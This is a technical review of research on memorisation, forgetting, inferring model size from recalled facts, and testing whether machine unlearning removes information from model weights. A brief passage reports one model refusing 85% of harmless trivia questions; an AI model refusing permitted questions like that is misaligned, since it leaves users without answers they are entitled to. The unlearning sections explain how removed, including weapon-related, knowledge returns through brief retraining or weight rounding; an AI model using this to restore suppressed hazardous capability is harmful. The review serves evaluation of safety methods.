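Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, later estimated memorisation scores for real networks. Besides outliers and mislabelled examples, the networks had memorised training images that clearly improved accuracy on visually similar test images, as the theory predicts. Feldman also cites results from training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single example. Such a method reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training. The gap was much smaller on handwritten digits, 98% against 99.2%. These methods also add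 noise to training, so the limit on memorisation may not explain all of the lost accuracy.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theories apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and suggests that memorised rare examples also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

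The theory includes no limit on storage, so it explains why keeping a rare item is useful but doesn't predict whether a network at capacity will keep it. Gu and colleagues' models, for example, learned almost none of the biographies below a certain frequency.

### Fading traces of early examples

A network may answer an example correctly but keep no trace of having trained on it. Researchers look for such traces with membership inference attacks, in which they try to tell training examples from unseen ones. If half of the tested examples were in the training data, random guessing is right 50% of the time.

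In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) count an example as forgotten if privacy attacks on it become less successful when the model has not been trained on it recently. The standard image, speech and language models they tested forgot examples over time, although they show that a network can in principle memorise data forever. They suggest that in training on very large datasets, early examples may be harder to detect at the end than later ones.

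The survey *Memorization in deep learning* describes research that found that how much models forgot depended mainly on the size of the dataset, the number of repetitions and the difficulty of the example. Repeated examples were harder to forget. The survey also reports that during the forgetting phase, attacks on typical examples succeeded about 50% of the time, less often than attacks on atypical ones.

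This is compatible with the finding by Toneva and colleagues that networks forgot atypical examples most, because their method measures whether a network keeps the correct label, while the attack measures whether the example left a detectable trace. A network can classify an ordinary photograph of a plane correctly by using what it has learned from thousands of others, so that one photograph leaves little trace, and removing it from the training data would change very little. An unusual photograph leaves a more recognisable trace because the network has to store something specific to classify it correctly, even though it may keep losing the correct label. An attack that does no better than guessing does not prove that the trace is gone, just as a failed probe does not.

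### Inserting known text into pretraining

In real training data, the possible causes of retention are correlated. For example, a famous person appears more often than an obscure one, in more varied contexts, and at more points in training. Researchers can separate these causes by inserting invented facts into a model's pretraining data. Because these facts exist nowhere else, the researchers know how many times the model has seen each one, and when.

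Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found that models with 7 billion parameters acquired facts during pretraining significantly more effectively than models with 1 billion (*How do large language models acquire factual knowledge during pretraining?*, cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*). The capacity experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li and by Gu and colleagues used invented people, and in both, the number of exposures strongly affected what the models learned.

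The effect of spacing is harder to isolate than the effect of frequency. If the data are shuffled, doubling the number of copies of a fact also halves the average interval between them. An experiment on spacing would give every fact the same number of exposures, placed close together for some facts and far apart for others. It would also have to test each fact after the same delay from its last exposure, because otherwise the widely spaced facts would benefit from having appeared more recently.

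### A law for model size and topic frequency

Surveys of finished models can cover much larger models than these experiments, but they cannot control the training data. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The research index OpenAlex lists 8.6 million works on the broadest topic, energy, and 32 on the narrowest, preventing school dropout in rural areas.

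An automated service looked up each reference and compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier with published records. The final score, between 0 and 1, multiplies the accuracy of these details by the relevance of the work to the topic. Human reviewers agreed with the service in 94.4% of their ratings, and all the disagreements concerned real works that it had failed to confirm. (Smith co-founded the service, so the check used only the other researchers' ratings.)

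For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted the average quality $q$ of a model's references on a topic with

$$q=\sigma\left(1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19\right),\qquad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. All 16 are dense models, which use all their weights for every token.

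For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the expression in brackets is $2.73+1.84-5.19=-0.62$, which gives a quality of 0.35. The same model should reach 0.57 on a topic with a million works. A model would need about 290 billion parameters to do as well on the smaller topic.

The equation accounts for 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and model size alone accounts for 42%. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 had average scores of 0.32 and 0.05. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored 0.61 and 0.45. The equation predicts 0.41 for both on a topic with about 38,000 works, which is the geometric mean of the 24 topics.

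According to the fitted constants, a model ten times as large does equally well on topics with about 1,600 times fewer works. Gu and colleagues found a much smaller effect, in which a tenfold increase in size lets a model learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. The results probably differ mainly because $S$ counts the works on a topic, not the mentions of any one work. If one topic has a thousand times more works than another, its best-known works don't necessarily appear a thousand times more often. The models could also give any references on a topic, and presumably gave the ones that were easiest to recall.

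Citation counts measure frequency more closely. Among the references that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly, the median work had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter version and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model also recalled less famous works. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Of the nine political science references from a 1-billion-parameter model, eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years of publication.

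Smith and colleagues motivate their equation by arguing that frequent exposure strengthens a fact's signal and that larger models have less interference from overlapping representations. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't derive the equation and that the data don't rule out other explanations. In Gu and colleagues' account, a small model never stores a rare fact because its capacity is better used for other things, which would also make recall rise with both size and frequency. The fit can't show whether the models stored the missing references but interference prevented their recall, or whether the models never stored them.

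The equation is also unreliable far outside the range of the data. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching a quality of 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, but their published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at least 80 times the size of the largest model used in the fit.

### Inferring the size of closed models

If larger models recall more obscure facts, the facts a model recalls should indicate its size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which first appeared in April 2026, Bojie Li used this idea to estimate the size of models whose makers don't publish it. Li assembled 1,400 questions, such as the founding year of a little-known museum or the research field of a computer scientist with few citations, and used six reference models of increasing size to sort them into seven levels of difficulty. Each question was assigned to the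 level of the smallest reference model that answered it correctly, or to the top level if none did.

The measured capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter motivates the method, but the estimates don't depend on it. Li instead fitted a straight line to models of known size:

$$\text{accuracy}=a+0.159\log_{10}N$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $a$ is a constant. The revised version of the paper uses 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and the line has an $R^2$ of 0.91. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points.

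Li measured the error range by leaving out each open model in turn and estimating its size from a line fitted to the others. The median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the actual size. The 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which answered 82.6% correctly, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Because accuracy rises slowly with size, a difference of five percentage points doubles an estimate.

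The original version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two problems. First, small models guess often, so the penalty for wrong answers should have made their scores on the hard levels negative, but the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper stated that it did not. This flattened the line relating score to model size, so a high score corresponded to a much larger model. Second, at least 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, for example because several researchers had the same name. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion.

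In reply, Li recalculated the estimates under several scoring rules. Rules that fitted the open models with an $R^2$ between 0.88 and 0.92 gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 3.1 to 8.8 trillion parameters. Fitting the open models closely therefore does little to narrow the estimates for the largest closed ones, partly because very few open models have a trillion parameters or more. Li conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The revised version drops the penalty, removes 89 questions and reports intervals.

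A more basic objection is that recall also depends on the training data, the length of training and the architecture. Among open models, Nvidia's Nemotron-70B has 70 billion parameters but appears from its answers to have about 490 billion, while Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion but appears to have about 18 billion. Safety training also distorts the estimates, because a refusal counts the same as not knowing the answer. At the fifth difficulty level, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15%.

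On average, though, changes in data and training methods between 2023 and 2026 seem to have mattered little. Li compared 100 open models from this period and found that accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Other researchers have reported that the number of parameters needed for a given performance on reasoning benchmarks halves about every 3.5 months. The same progress in recalling facts would have added about 1.3 points a month. Sturb and LawrenceC tested Li's finding in several ways on the April data, and it held up each time.

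Li also compared how well total parameters and parameters used per token predict recall in mixture-of-experts models. Total parameters predicted it better, with an $R^2$ of 0.67 compared with 0.41, which suggests that these models store facts across all their experts. Sturb and LawrenceC caution that the narrow range of parameters used per token exaggerates this difference. In the April version, the size estimates had a median error of a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for parameters used per token.

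### Which facts models recall

Li also found that, for 345 computer scientists, citation counts and a related index of impact explained only about 35% of the variation in how often models recognised them. Models hardly ever recognised researchers with fewer than 50 citations, but they also failed to recognise many with more than 10,000. They did much better with researchers who had created widely used software, whose names also appear in tutorials and documentation.

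Li compared questions about names with questions about founding or opening years for bridges, museums, universities and similar subjects. Li measured each subject's prominence by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover it.

| Language editions | Names recalled | Years recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

Models recalled the names of prominent subjects far more often than the years associated with them. A text that mentions a famous bridge nearly always gives its name but seldom the year it opened. Recall of a fact seems to depend on how often the training text states that fact, rather than how often it mentions the subject. Li did not count how often each fact was stated. The rows of the table may also contain different mixtures of subjects, which could explain why the last figure for years is lower than the one above it.

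Recall also varied with the type of subject. At equal prominence, models recalled the founding years of journals about 20 percentage points more often than expected and those of towns and other places about 31 points less often. Li's explanation is that bibliographies are full of dates for journals, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its encyclopedia article.

### Frequency, recency, distinctiveness and size

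Experimenters have varied some of the possible causes deliberately, but the surveys of finished models could only observe them.

| Possible cause | Varied in experiments | Observed in finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Exposures to invented people (Allen-Zhu and Li; Gu and colleagues) | Works per topic (Smith and colleagues); prominence on Wikipedia (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*) |
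| Spacing | Not separated from frequency | Not measured |
| Recency | Order of training on old and new facts (Kaplan and colleagues; Palit and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Distinctiveness | Random labels and noisy pixels (Toneva and colleagues); invented names (Kaplan and colleagues) | Common and unusual names (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*) |
| Model size | Models trained at several sizes on the same kind of data (Allen-Zhu and Li; Gu and colleagues) | 16 dense models (Smith and colleagues); 93 open models (*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*) |

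The evidence is strongest for frequency and model size, where controlled experiments and surveys give consistent results. The surveys alone would be weaker evidence because a developer's larger models may also have had more or better training data. The experiments show that frequency and size can affect what a model keeps, and the surveys suggest that this holds for models hundreds of times larger than those in the experiments.

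Distinctiveness has opposite effects in different experiments. Toneva and colleagues' networks forgot unusual images most, but in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, learning facts about distinctive identifiers disturbed real facts much less than learning facts about realistic place names. The difference probably depends on whether similar items share an answer. Similar photographs usually have the same label, so practice on one helps with the others. Similar place names have unrelated answers, so correcting one can disturb the others but not help them.

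The survey data on names fit this pattern but don't establish it. In Li's sample, models recognised 44.6% of researchers with unusual names and 22.6% of those with common East Asian names, after adjusting for citations. Interference between people with similar names could cause this gap, but so could ambiguity in questions about common names. Li found that the citation database had also confused several namesakes.

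### Forgotten or never learned

Forgetting is a fall in performance, so a survey that measures finished models only once can't distinguish it from other causes of failure. If a model doesn't give the founding year of a small town, its training data may have included the year too rarely for the model to learn it, or not at all. The model may have learned the year and lost it during later training. It may also still encode the year but fail to recall it when asked directly, as Calderon and colleagues found for many facts, or it may refuse to answer.

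To tell these cases apart, researchers need the training data and copies of the model from different stages of training. They could count how often the data state each fact, then ask every copy the same question in several wordings. If the model consistently gave the right year at one stage but not at a later one, it must have forgotten the year. If no copy ever gave the right answer or ranked it above plausible alternatives, the model probably never learned it. Asking about facts that are not in the training data would show how often the model guesses such answers correctly.

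## Tests of whether unlearning removes information

In unlearning, a developer changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Some people ask developers to erase their personal data, a right that European law gives them. Other requests are to remove copyrighted text that a model can reproduce, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The information is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so the developer can't simply delete a record.

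These requests have different aims. People who withdraw their data want its influence gone, even if the model could learn the same things from other sources. With knowledge about weapons, the aim is to remove a capability, whichever documents it came from. A model can have most of a capability without having trained on the data in question, as Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) found in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*. They fine-tuned one copy of a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and another copy on only 900 of them. Across three such models and two sets of questions, the copies trained on 900 questions still answered 77–82% of the other 100 correctly in the main experiments.

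### The retrained reference model

For removing influence, the standard of success is a retrained reference model, which a developer trains from scratch without the data to be removed. Let $\mathcal A$ be the training procedure, $D$ all the training data, $D_f$ the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set, which is everything else. An unlearning method $\mathcal U$ should then achieve

$$\mathcal U(\mathcal A(D),D_f)\approx\mathcal A(D_r)$$

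The reference shows how well a model does on the forget set without having seen it. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, an unlearned model that still answers 80% of the forget-set questions correctly may match the reference exactly, while one that answers only 10% has lost far too much.

People want unlearning methods because retraining a large language model for every request would take as much compute as training it the first time. To keep the retrained reference model practical, researchers mostly study small image classifiers or remove knowledge that they added by fine-tuning. In the second case, the reference needs only another round of fine-tuning.

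The retrained reference model also varies between runs, because the random starting weights and the order of examples change. An unlearned model may differ from a retrained model no more than two retrained models differ from each other. To allow for this, *Erased, but Not Gone* uses ten retrained classifiers and the range of differences among them.

A retrained model can contain something that the original lacks. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove this with an invented data set in which a simple shortcut always predicts the label. A more complicated pattern agrees with the label in the retain set and contradicts it in the forget set. If the forget set is 1% of the data, the pattern contradicts the label there with a strength of 0.99 and agrees with it in the other 99% with a strength of 0.01. The two effects cancel exactly, so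 the original model learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, the pattern becomes useful, and a model retrained for long enough relies on it almost entirely. To match that model, an unlearning method would have to add the pattern as well as remove something. In this example, fine-tuning on random labels never reaches the right balance between pattern and shortcut, and gradient ascent can take nearly as long as retraining.

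Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, propose a test that needs no reference model. They argue that examples a network has trained on leave a shared trace, so its responses to one half of a training subset should depend statistically on its responses to the other half. The test measures this dependence for the forget set and checks whether it is closer to that of known training data or of unseen data. They tried it on classifiers retrained without 5% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The F1 score for telling trained groups from untrained ones (1 is perfect) was 0.87 for groups of 400 images and 0.99 for groups of 2,000. With another network design, the scores were only 0.69 and 0.81. The test also can't tell whether a model has forgotten one person, because it needs hundreds of examples at a time.

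### How unlearning methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so the method has no built-in stopping point, and the changes to shared weights can damage the model's performance on other data. Most versions therefore add a second term that either trains the model on the retain set or uses KL divergence to penalise changes in its predictions on that set.

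Negative preference optimisation (NPO) borrows from methods that train models on human preferences. It treats the forget set as a collection of rejected answers, and in effect it is gradient ascent with a brake. If $r$ is the model's present probability for a passage divided by its original probability, NPO multiplies each gradient-ascent step by

$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is a setting, often 0.1. At the start $r=1$ and the factor is 1. Once the probability of every token in a 100-token passage has halved, $r=2^{-100}$ and the factor is about 0.002, so the method has almost stopped pushing.

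Other methods redirect internal representations. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a random direction, which leaves the later layers little they can use. It also keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values.

Retraining from partitions avoids the question of leftover information. The developer splits the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model whose part contained it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. However, each model trains on less data, which can lower accuracy, and 20 removal requests, one for each part, take as much computation as retraining everything.

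### Tests of the output

Most evaluations report accuracy on the forget set, accuracy on the retain set and the success of membership inference attacks. The better ones also report the same figures for a reference model retrained without the forget set.

TOFU, a 2024 benchmark, makes this comparison practical by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, unlearn a few of them, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the others. MUSE, also from 2024, uses news articles and the Harry Potter books. It checks whether a model still reproduces passages word for word, answers questions about them, or reveals that it was trained on them. It also tests how well an unlearning method handles large or repeated requests. OpenUnlearning combines such benchmarks in shared software and tests how trustworthy their measures are.

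Researchers usually treat lower accuracy on the forget set as better unlearning. Khan and colleagues tested this assumption on 234 unlearned models, made with six methods at three learning rates. They scored each model by how close its accuracies on the forget and retain sets were to those of the reference model. At the lowest learning rate, ranking the methods for one of the models by forget accuracy gave almost the same order as ranking them by closeness to the reference. At the highest rate, the two rankings were exact opposites on one set of questions. The most aggressive methods had pushed forget accuracy far below the reference model's and destroyed much of the knowledge the models were meant to retain. A comparison at a single learning rate can therefore favour whichever method suits that rate.

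Membership inference was no better a guide in Khan and colleagues' experiments, where its success had no reliable relationship with closeness to the reference. In one case, the attack separated the forget set from unseen questions better in the reference, which had trained on neither, than in the original model (0.19 versus 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect separation). The attack must have relied on some difference between the two groups of questions that was unrelated to training.

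A mistake in the fine-tuning meant to teach the forget set can make all these scores meaningless. Khan and colleagues deliberately reintroduced two ordinary coding errors at this stage. One stopped training after a single pass through the data, and the other calculated the loss over the whole text rather than the answer alone. Both runs finished normally, but the gain in accuracy specific to the forget set fell from 31 percentage points with the correct code to 2 and −4 points, so there was nothing to unlearn.

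A small change in the question can also bring back an answer. Khan and colleagues trained models with the answer options in varying orders. After unlearning, these models answered 25% of apparently forgotten science questions when the options came in a new order, compared with 6% for the reference. Reordering the options adds no information about the answer, so the difference suggests unlearning had left some answers in the weights.

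### Relearning in language models

The most common test of whether information remains is to retrain an unlearned model briefly and see what returns. Deeb and Roger did this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) for gradient ascent, RMU and training on incorrect facts. They retrained each model on some of the removed facts and tested it on others that could not be guessed from them. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, accuracy returned to at least 88% of its original level with every method, as long as unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact. Most of the tested answers must therefore still have been in the weights. They also warn that unlearning may look more robust than it is when researchers test it on facts they have just added by fine-tuning, as TOFU does.

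Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied relearning to more methods and to long series of requests. One of their models was Yi-6B, which has 6 billion parameters. Its original accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set, which consisted of scientific paper abstracts and computer code, and 65.5% on the retain set. After 100 consecutive removal requests, they briefly fine-tuned the model on the entire forget set.

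| Method and learning rate | Forget set, after unlearning | Forget set, after relearning | Retain set, after unlearning | Retain set, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Random labels, 0.000005 | 0.1% | 80.8% | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| NPO, 0.000005 | 51.0% | 82.7% | 52.3% | 65.5% |
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
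| NPO, 0.00003 | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that unlearning at the lower learning rate suppressed the information without erasing it. Their evidence from the forget set is weaker than Deeb and Roger's because relearning used the same text as the test. Accuracy after relearning rose above its original level. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning may have strengthened the relevant features, but the extra training could also explain the increase. Giving the original model the same extra training would distinguish between these explanations.

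The retain set provides better evidence. In the first row, accuracy on it rose from 6.2% to 65.0%, although the relearning data contained only the forget set. A short round of fine-tuning on other text could hardly have retaught the model all of this, so most of the knowledge it was meant to keep must have survived the collapse. The knowledge it was meant to lose could plausibly have been intact but inaccessible too.

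At the higher rate, gradient ascent ruined the model. Xu and colleagues call this irreversible forgetting, which is accurate for their brief relearning, but longer training might still recover something. The result also exposed a weakness of membership inference. After relearning, the attack's score rose to 74.5 (50 is chance), above the original model's 70.8, although the ruined model got only 2.1% of the forget set right. The attack had detected a difference in probability between the two sets of text, which can exist even if the model can't reproduce either.

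Xu and colleagues also looked for lasting removal with little other damage, and came closest with WAGLE, which changes only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. Unlearning lowered forget-set accuracy from 78.9% to 37.8% and retain-set accuracy from 65.5% to 55.9%. Relearning on retained data raised forget-set accuracy to only 46.9%. In another run, relearning on unrelated data raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%. Xu and colleagues rightly call the forgetting only seemingly irreversible, because neither test used any of the forget set, and in the main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

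### Rounding the weights

Some information returns without retraining. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. At full precision, the unlearned models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits each, they showed 83% of it.

Rounding a model's weights can recover forgotten knowledge because careful unlearning changes each weight very little. Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 0.54 to 0.52. If the rounded format allows only multiples of 0.1, both values become 0.5, and the change disappears. Rounding adds no information about the forgotten text, so the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

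Rounding can fail to recover information that a model still holds. Xu and colleagues found that rounding, special prompts and worked examples all failed to restore collapsed models, although relearning could.

### Controls that never learned the material

Relearning tests of unlearning need a control, especially when they use examples from the forget set, because those examples can teach the network the information again even if unlearning removed it. The fairest control is a network retrained from scratch without the forget set, then given the same relearning.

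*Erased, but Not Gone* includes this control for classifiers that had unlearned one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The classifiers were retrained on five images of that class until they recognised 90% of its test images.

| Network | Successful runs | Passes needed | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
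| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, and POUR-D, which changes the internal representations, both relearned faster than the control. At the midpoints of their ranges, the savings were about a third for SSD and two thirds for POUR-D. SCRUB had 0% accuracy on the other classes, so it may appear fastest only because it learned to label every image as the forgotten class. Each method had only three runs.

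Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, ran a version of the test that uses real images only to evaluate the result, not for training. They generated random lists of numbers in the form that the network's last layer takes as input, and had the network classify them. They relabeled the lists classified with the least confidence as the forgotten class, kept the network's labels for those classified with the most confidence, and trained only the last layer on both groups.

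After this procedure, networks that had never seen the missing class of CIFAR-10 correctly classified 32.7% of its images on average. This happens because a network's output for an image of an unfamiliar class is often uncertain, and the new last layer has learned to assign the missing label to uncertain cases. Without this control, a recovery to 33% after unlearning would have looked like evidence that the network still held information about the class.

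Dehghani and colleagues also ran an older test on the same networks. This test uses five real images to set the last layer's weights for the forgotten class. The table gives the average share of that class's images that each network recognised afterwards. TinyImageNet is a harder set of small photographs with 200 classes.

| Network | CIFAR-10, no images | CIFAR-10, five images | TinyImageNet, no images | TinyImageNet, five images |
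|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 32.7% | 10.5% | 39.4% | 4.2% |
| SCRUB | 33.2% | 1.4% | 35.8% | 59.2% |
| SalUn | 80.9% | 44.4% | 22.8% | 57.8% |
| DELETE | 95.2% | 75.9% | 33.8% | 48.4% |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 70.9% | 44.2% | 86.2% |

On CIFAR-10, SCRUB did no better than the control in either test, while DELETE and Bad Teacher did far better in both. The researchers report that after unlearning with Bad Teacher, the images of one forgotten class still formed a tight cluster in the network's representations, which makes them easy to label again.

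The two tests gave different results on TinyImageNet. Of the ten methods that Dehghani and colleagues tried, only two exceeded the control on average in the test without images, but all ten exceeded it by a wide margin in the test with five images. Since both tests used the same networks, a score matching the control in one test is poor evidence of erasure. Dehghani and colleagues emphasise the highest result across the forgotten classes, which shows each method's worst case but makes typical recovery look greater than these averages do.

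### Restoring and comparing internal features

Linear probes, which only read a network's features, need the same control as relearning. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, went beyond reading features and put them back. They took an image classifier that had been through general pretraining, fine-tuned it on ten classes, and applied 12 unlearning methods to remove one class, such as birds. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as a combination of a few features from a long list, identified 20 features typical of birds. For each of them, Jang and colleagues replaced the unlearned model's value $h_{\text{unl}}$ with

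$$h_{\text{unl}}+\alpha\,(h_{\text{orig}}-h_{\text{unl}})$$

where $h_{\text{orig}}$ is the value in the original model for the same image. If the rest of the unlearned network then recognised birds, they concluded that unlearning had suppressed the class without deleting it.

Most of the methods failed this test. Training on random labels had lowered accuracy on birds to 0%, and the restored features raised it to 100% at all three layers tested. However, accuracy also rose from 0% to between 96% and 99.6% for a model fine-tuned from the same pretrained network without birds. Jang and colleagues attribute this to general features that survive from pretraining. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the test can't measure what a model retained from the forget set itself.

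The procedure also supplies much of the information needed to identify the correct class. The inserted values come from a model that recognises birds, and choosing one class in ten takes only 3.3 bits. Jang and colleagues used $\alpha=10$, which pushes the features past their original values. If a feature is 0.1 in the unlearned model and 0.6 in the original, the formula gives 5.1. Smaller values of $\alpha$, and a control that inserts equally strong features of some other class, would make the result easier to interpret.

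One method, EU-K, stayed at 0% throughout. It resets some layers and retrains them on the retain set. Jang and colleagues count this as effective deletion. But EU-K usually resets only the last few layers, so the bird features may still be in the unchanged earlier layers, with no later layer able to connect them to the name.

*Erased, but Not Gone* compares networks without inserting anything, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA takes the inner product of the activations for each pair of images in one network, then measures how well the table of these products matches the table from another network. A score of 1 means the tables are the same apart from scale. On images of the forgotten class, any two retrained networks typically scored between 0.78 and 0.84, while the original network scored 0.58 against the retrained ones.

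SCRUB, SSD, Amnesiac and a variant of POUR-D got 0% of the forgotten images right and kept at least 97% accuracy on the rest, but their CKA scores all fell outside the retrained range. SSD scored 0.60, hardly closer to retraining than the original network. Amnesiac scored 0.09, much further away than the original, so it had clearly changed the network. It was also the only method for which the class never recovered in the relearning test. A mismatch with retraining can mean leftover information or new damage, and CKA alone can't distinguish them.

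Khan and colleagues found the same conflict between outputs and activations. Of the 170 unlearned models whose retained accuracy was still good, the scores of 78% had moved closer to the reference's, but the activations of 94% had moved further away.

Dolgova and colleagues distinguish features that an unlearned network should have lost from features it should have gained or kept. They applied eight unlearning methods to make networks forget a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training images. They then froze each network except for a new last layer, which they trained to recognise 102 kinds of flower. Networks retrained without the removed images reached 90.3% accuracy, and the original networks reached 89.7%. The unlearned networks ranged from 89.7% down to 75.5%, and generally scored lower the more of the retrained networks' features they lacked. Inserting the missing features into networks unlearned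 with SalUn restored most of the lost accuracy, but inserting random features did not. Much of what these methods removed was therefore useful for other tasks and would have been kept by proper retraining.

### What makes information hard to remove

According to *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025), facts that appear more often in a language model's pretraining data are harder to unlearn. This agrees with the earlier evidence that models recall frequent facts best. When a fact occurs in thousands of documents, it is also hard to identify all of them, so a forget set will usually miss some.

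Overlap with retained knowledge is a second obstacle. *What Makes Unlearning Hard and What to Do About It* (2024) reports that removal is harder when the forget and retain sets have similar internal representations, and when the network has memorised the forget set more strongly. Overlap also causes unlearning to damage retained knowledge, for the same reason that learning realistic made-up place names disturbed knowledge of real ones in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments.

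The most extreme overlap is an exact duplicate. Khan and colleagues found that one popular set of 4,377 questions about images contained only 1,175 different ones, most of them repeated with the answer options in another order. In a random sample of 1,000, about half of the questions in the forget set had a duplicate in the retain set, so a method that uses both sets is trained to forget and to remember the same questions.

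*Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) argues that setting many weights to zero brings unlearning methods that need little compute closer to retraining. The paper's L1-Sparse method fine-tunes the model on the retain set and penalises the total size of the weights, which drives many of them towards zero. In Jang and colleagues' restoration test, L1-Sparse was as easy to reverse as most other methods, with 98–99% of birds recognised again. Retraining gave nearly the same result, so this test doesn't show whether sparsity helps. The test separated the methods better on a second set of images, where restoring features at the earliest layer tested brought back 85% of the class with L1-Sparse and 43% with retraining, showing no sign of an advantage from sparsity.

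The evidence on sparse updates is also mixed. SalUn changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set. In Dehghani and colleagues' test without images, networks unlearned with SalUn recovered far more of the missing class than the control on CIFAR-10 but less on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. WAGLE had the best result in Xu and colleagues' tests, but they used weaker relearning on it than on the other methods. Changing few weights can limit damage to other knowledge, as it did in the experiments with memory layers, but it removes a fact only if those weights are the ones that store it.

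### Filtering the data before training

A developer who knows in advance what a model should not learn can leave it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by automatically filtering out text related to biological threats and pretraining language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The filtered models had little knowledge of the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. To test how long this would last, the researchers then trained the models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Filtering withstood this training for more than ten times as long as existing methods applied after pretraining.

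The likely reason is that further training can restore access to a suppressed fact with small changes to the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn the fact from scratch. A filtered model is in effect a retrained reference for a capability, and would also be the right control for relearning tests of unlearned language models. If an unlearned model relearns a subject no faster than a filtered model of the same size learns it, there is little sign that the unlearned model retained information about the subject.

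Filtering the training data can't meet a removal request that arrives after training, and it works only as well as the filter recognises the unwanted text. A model may also infer some of the removed information by combining documents that look harmless individually. Filtering controls only what is in the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.
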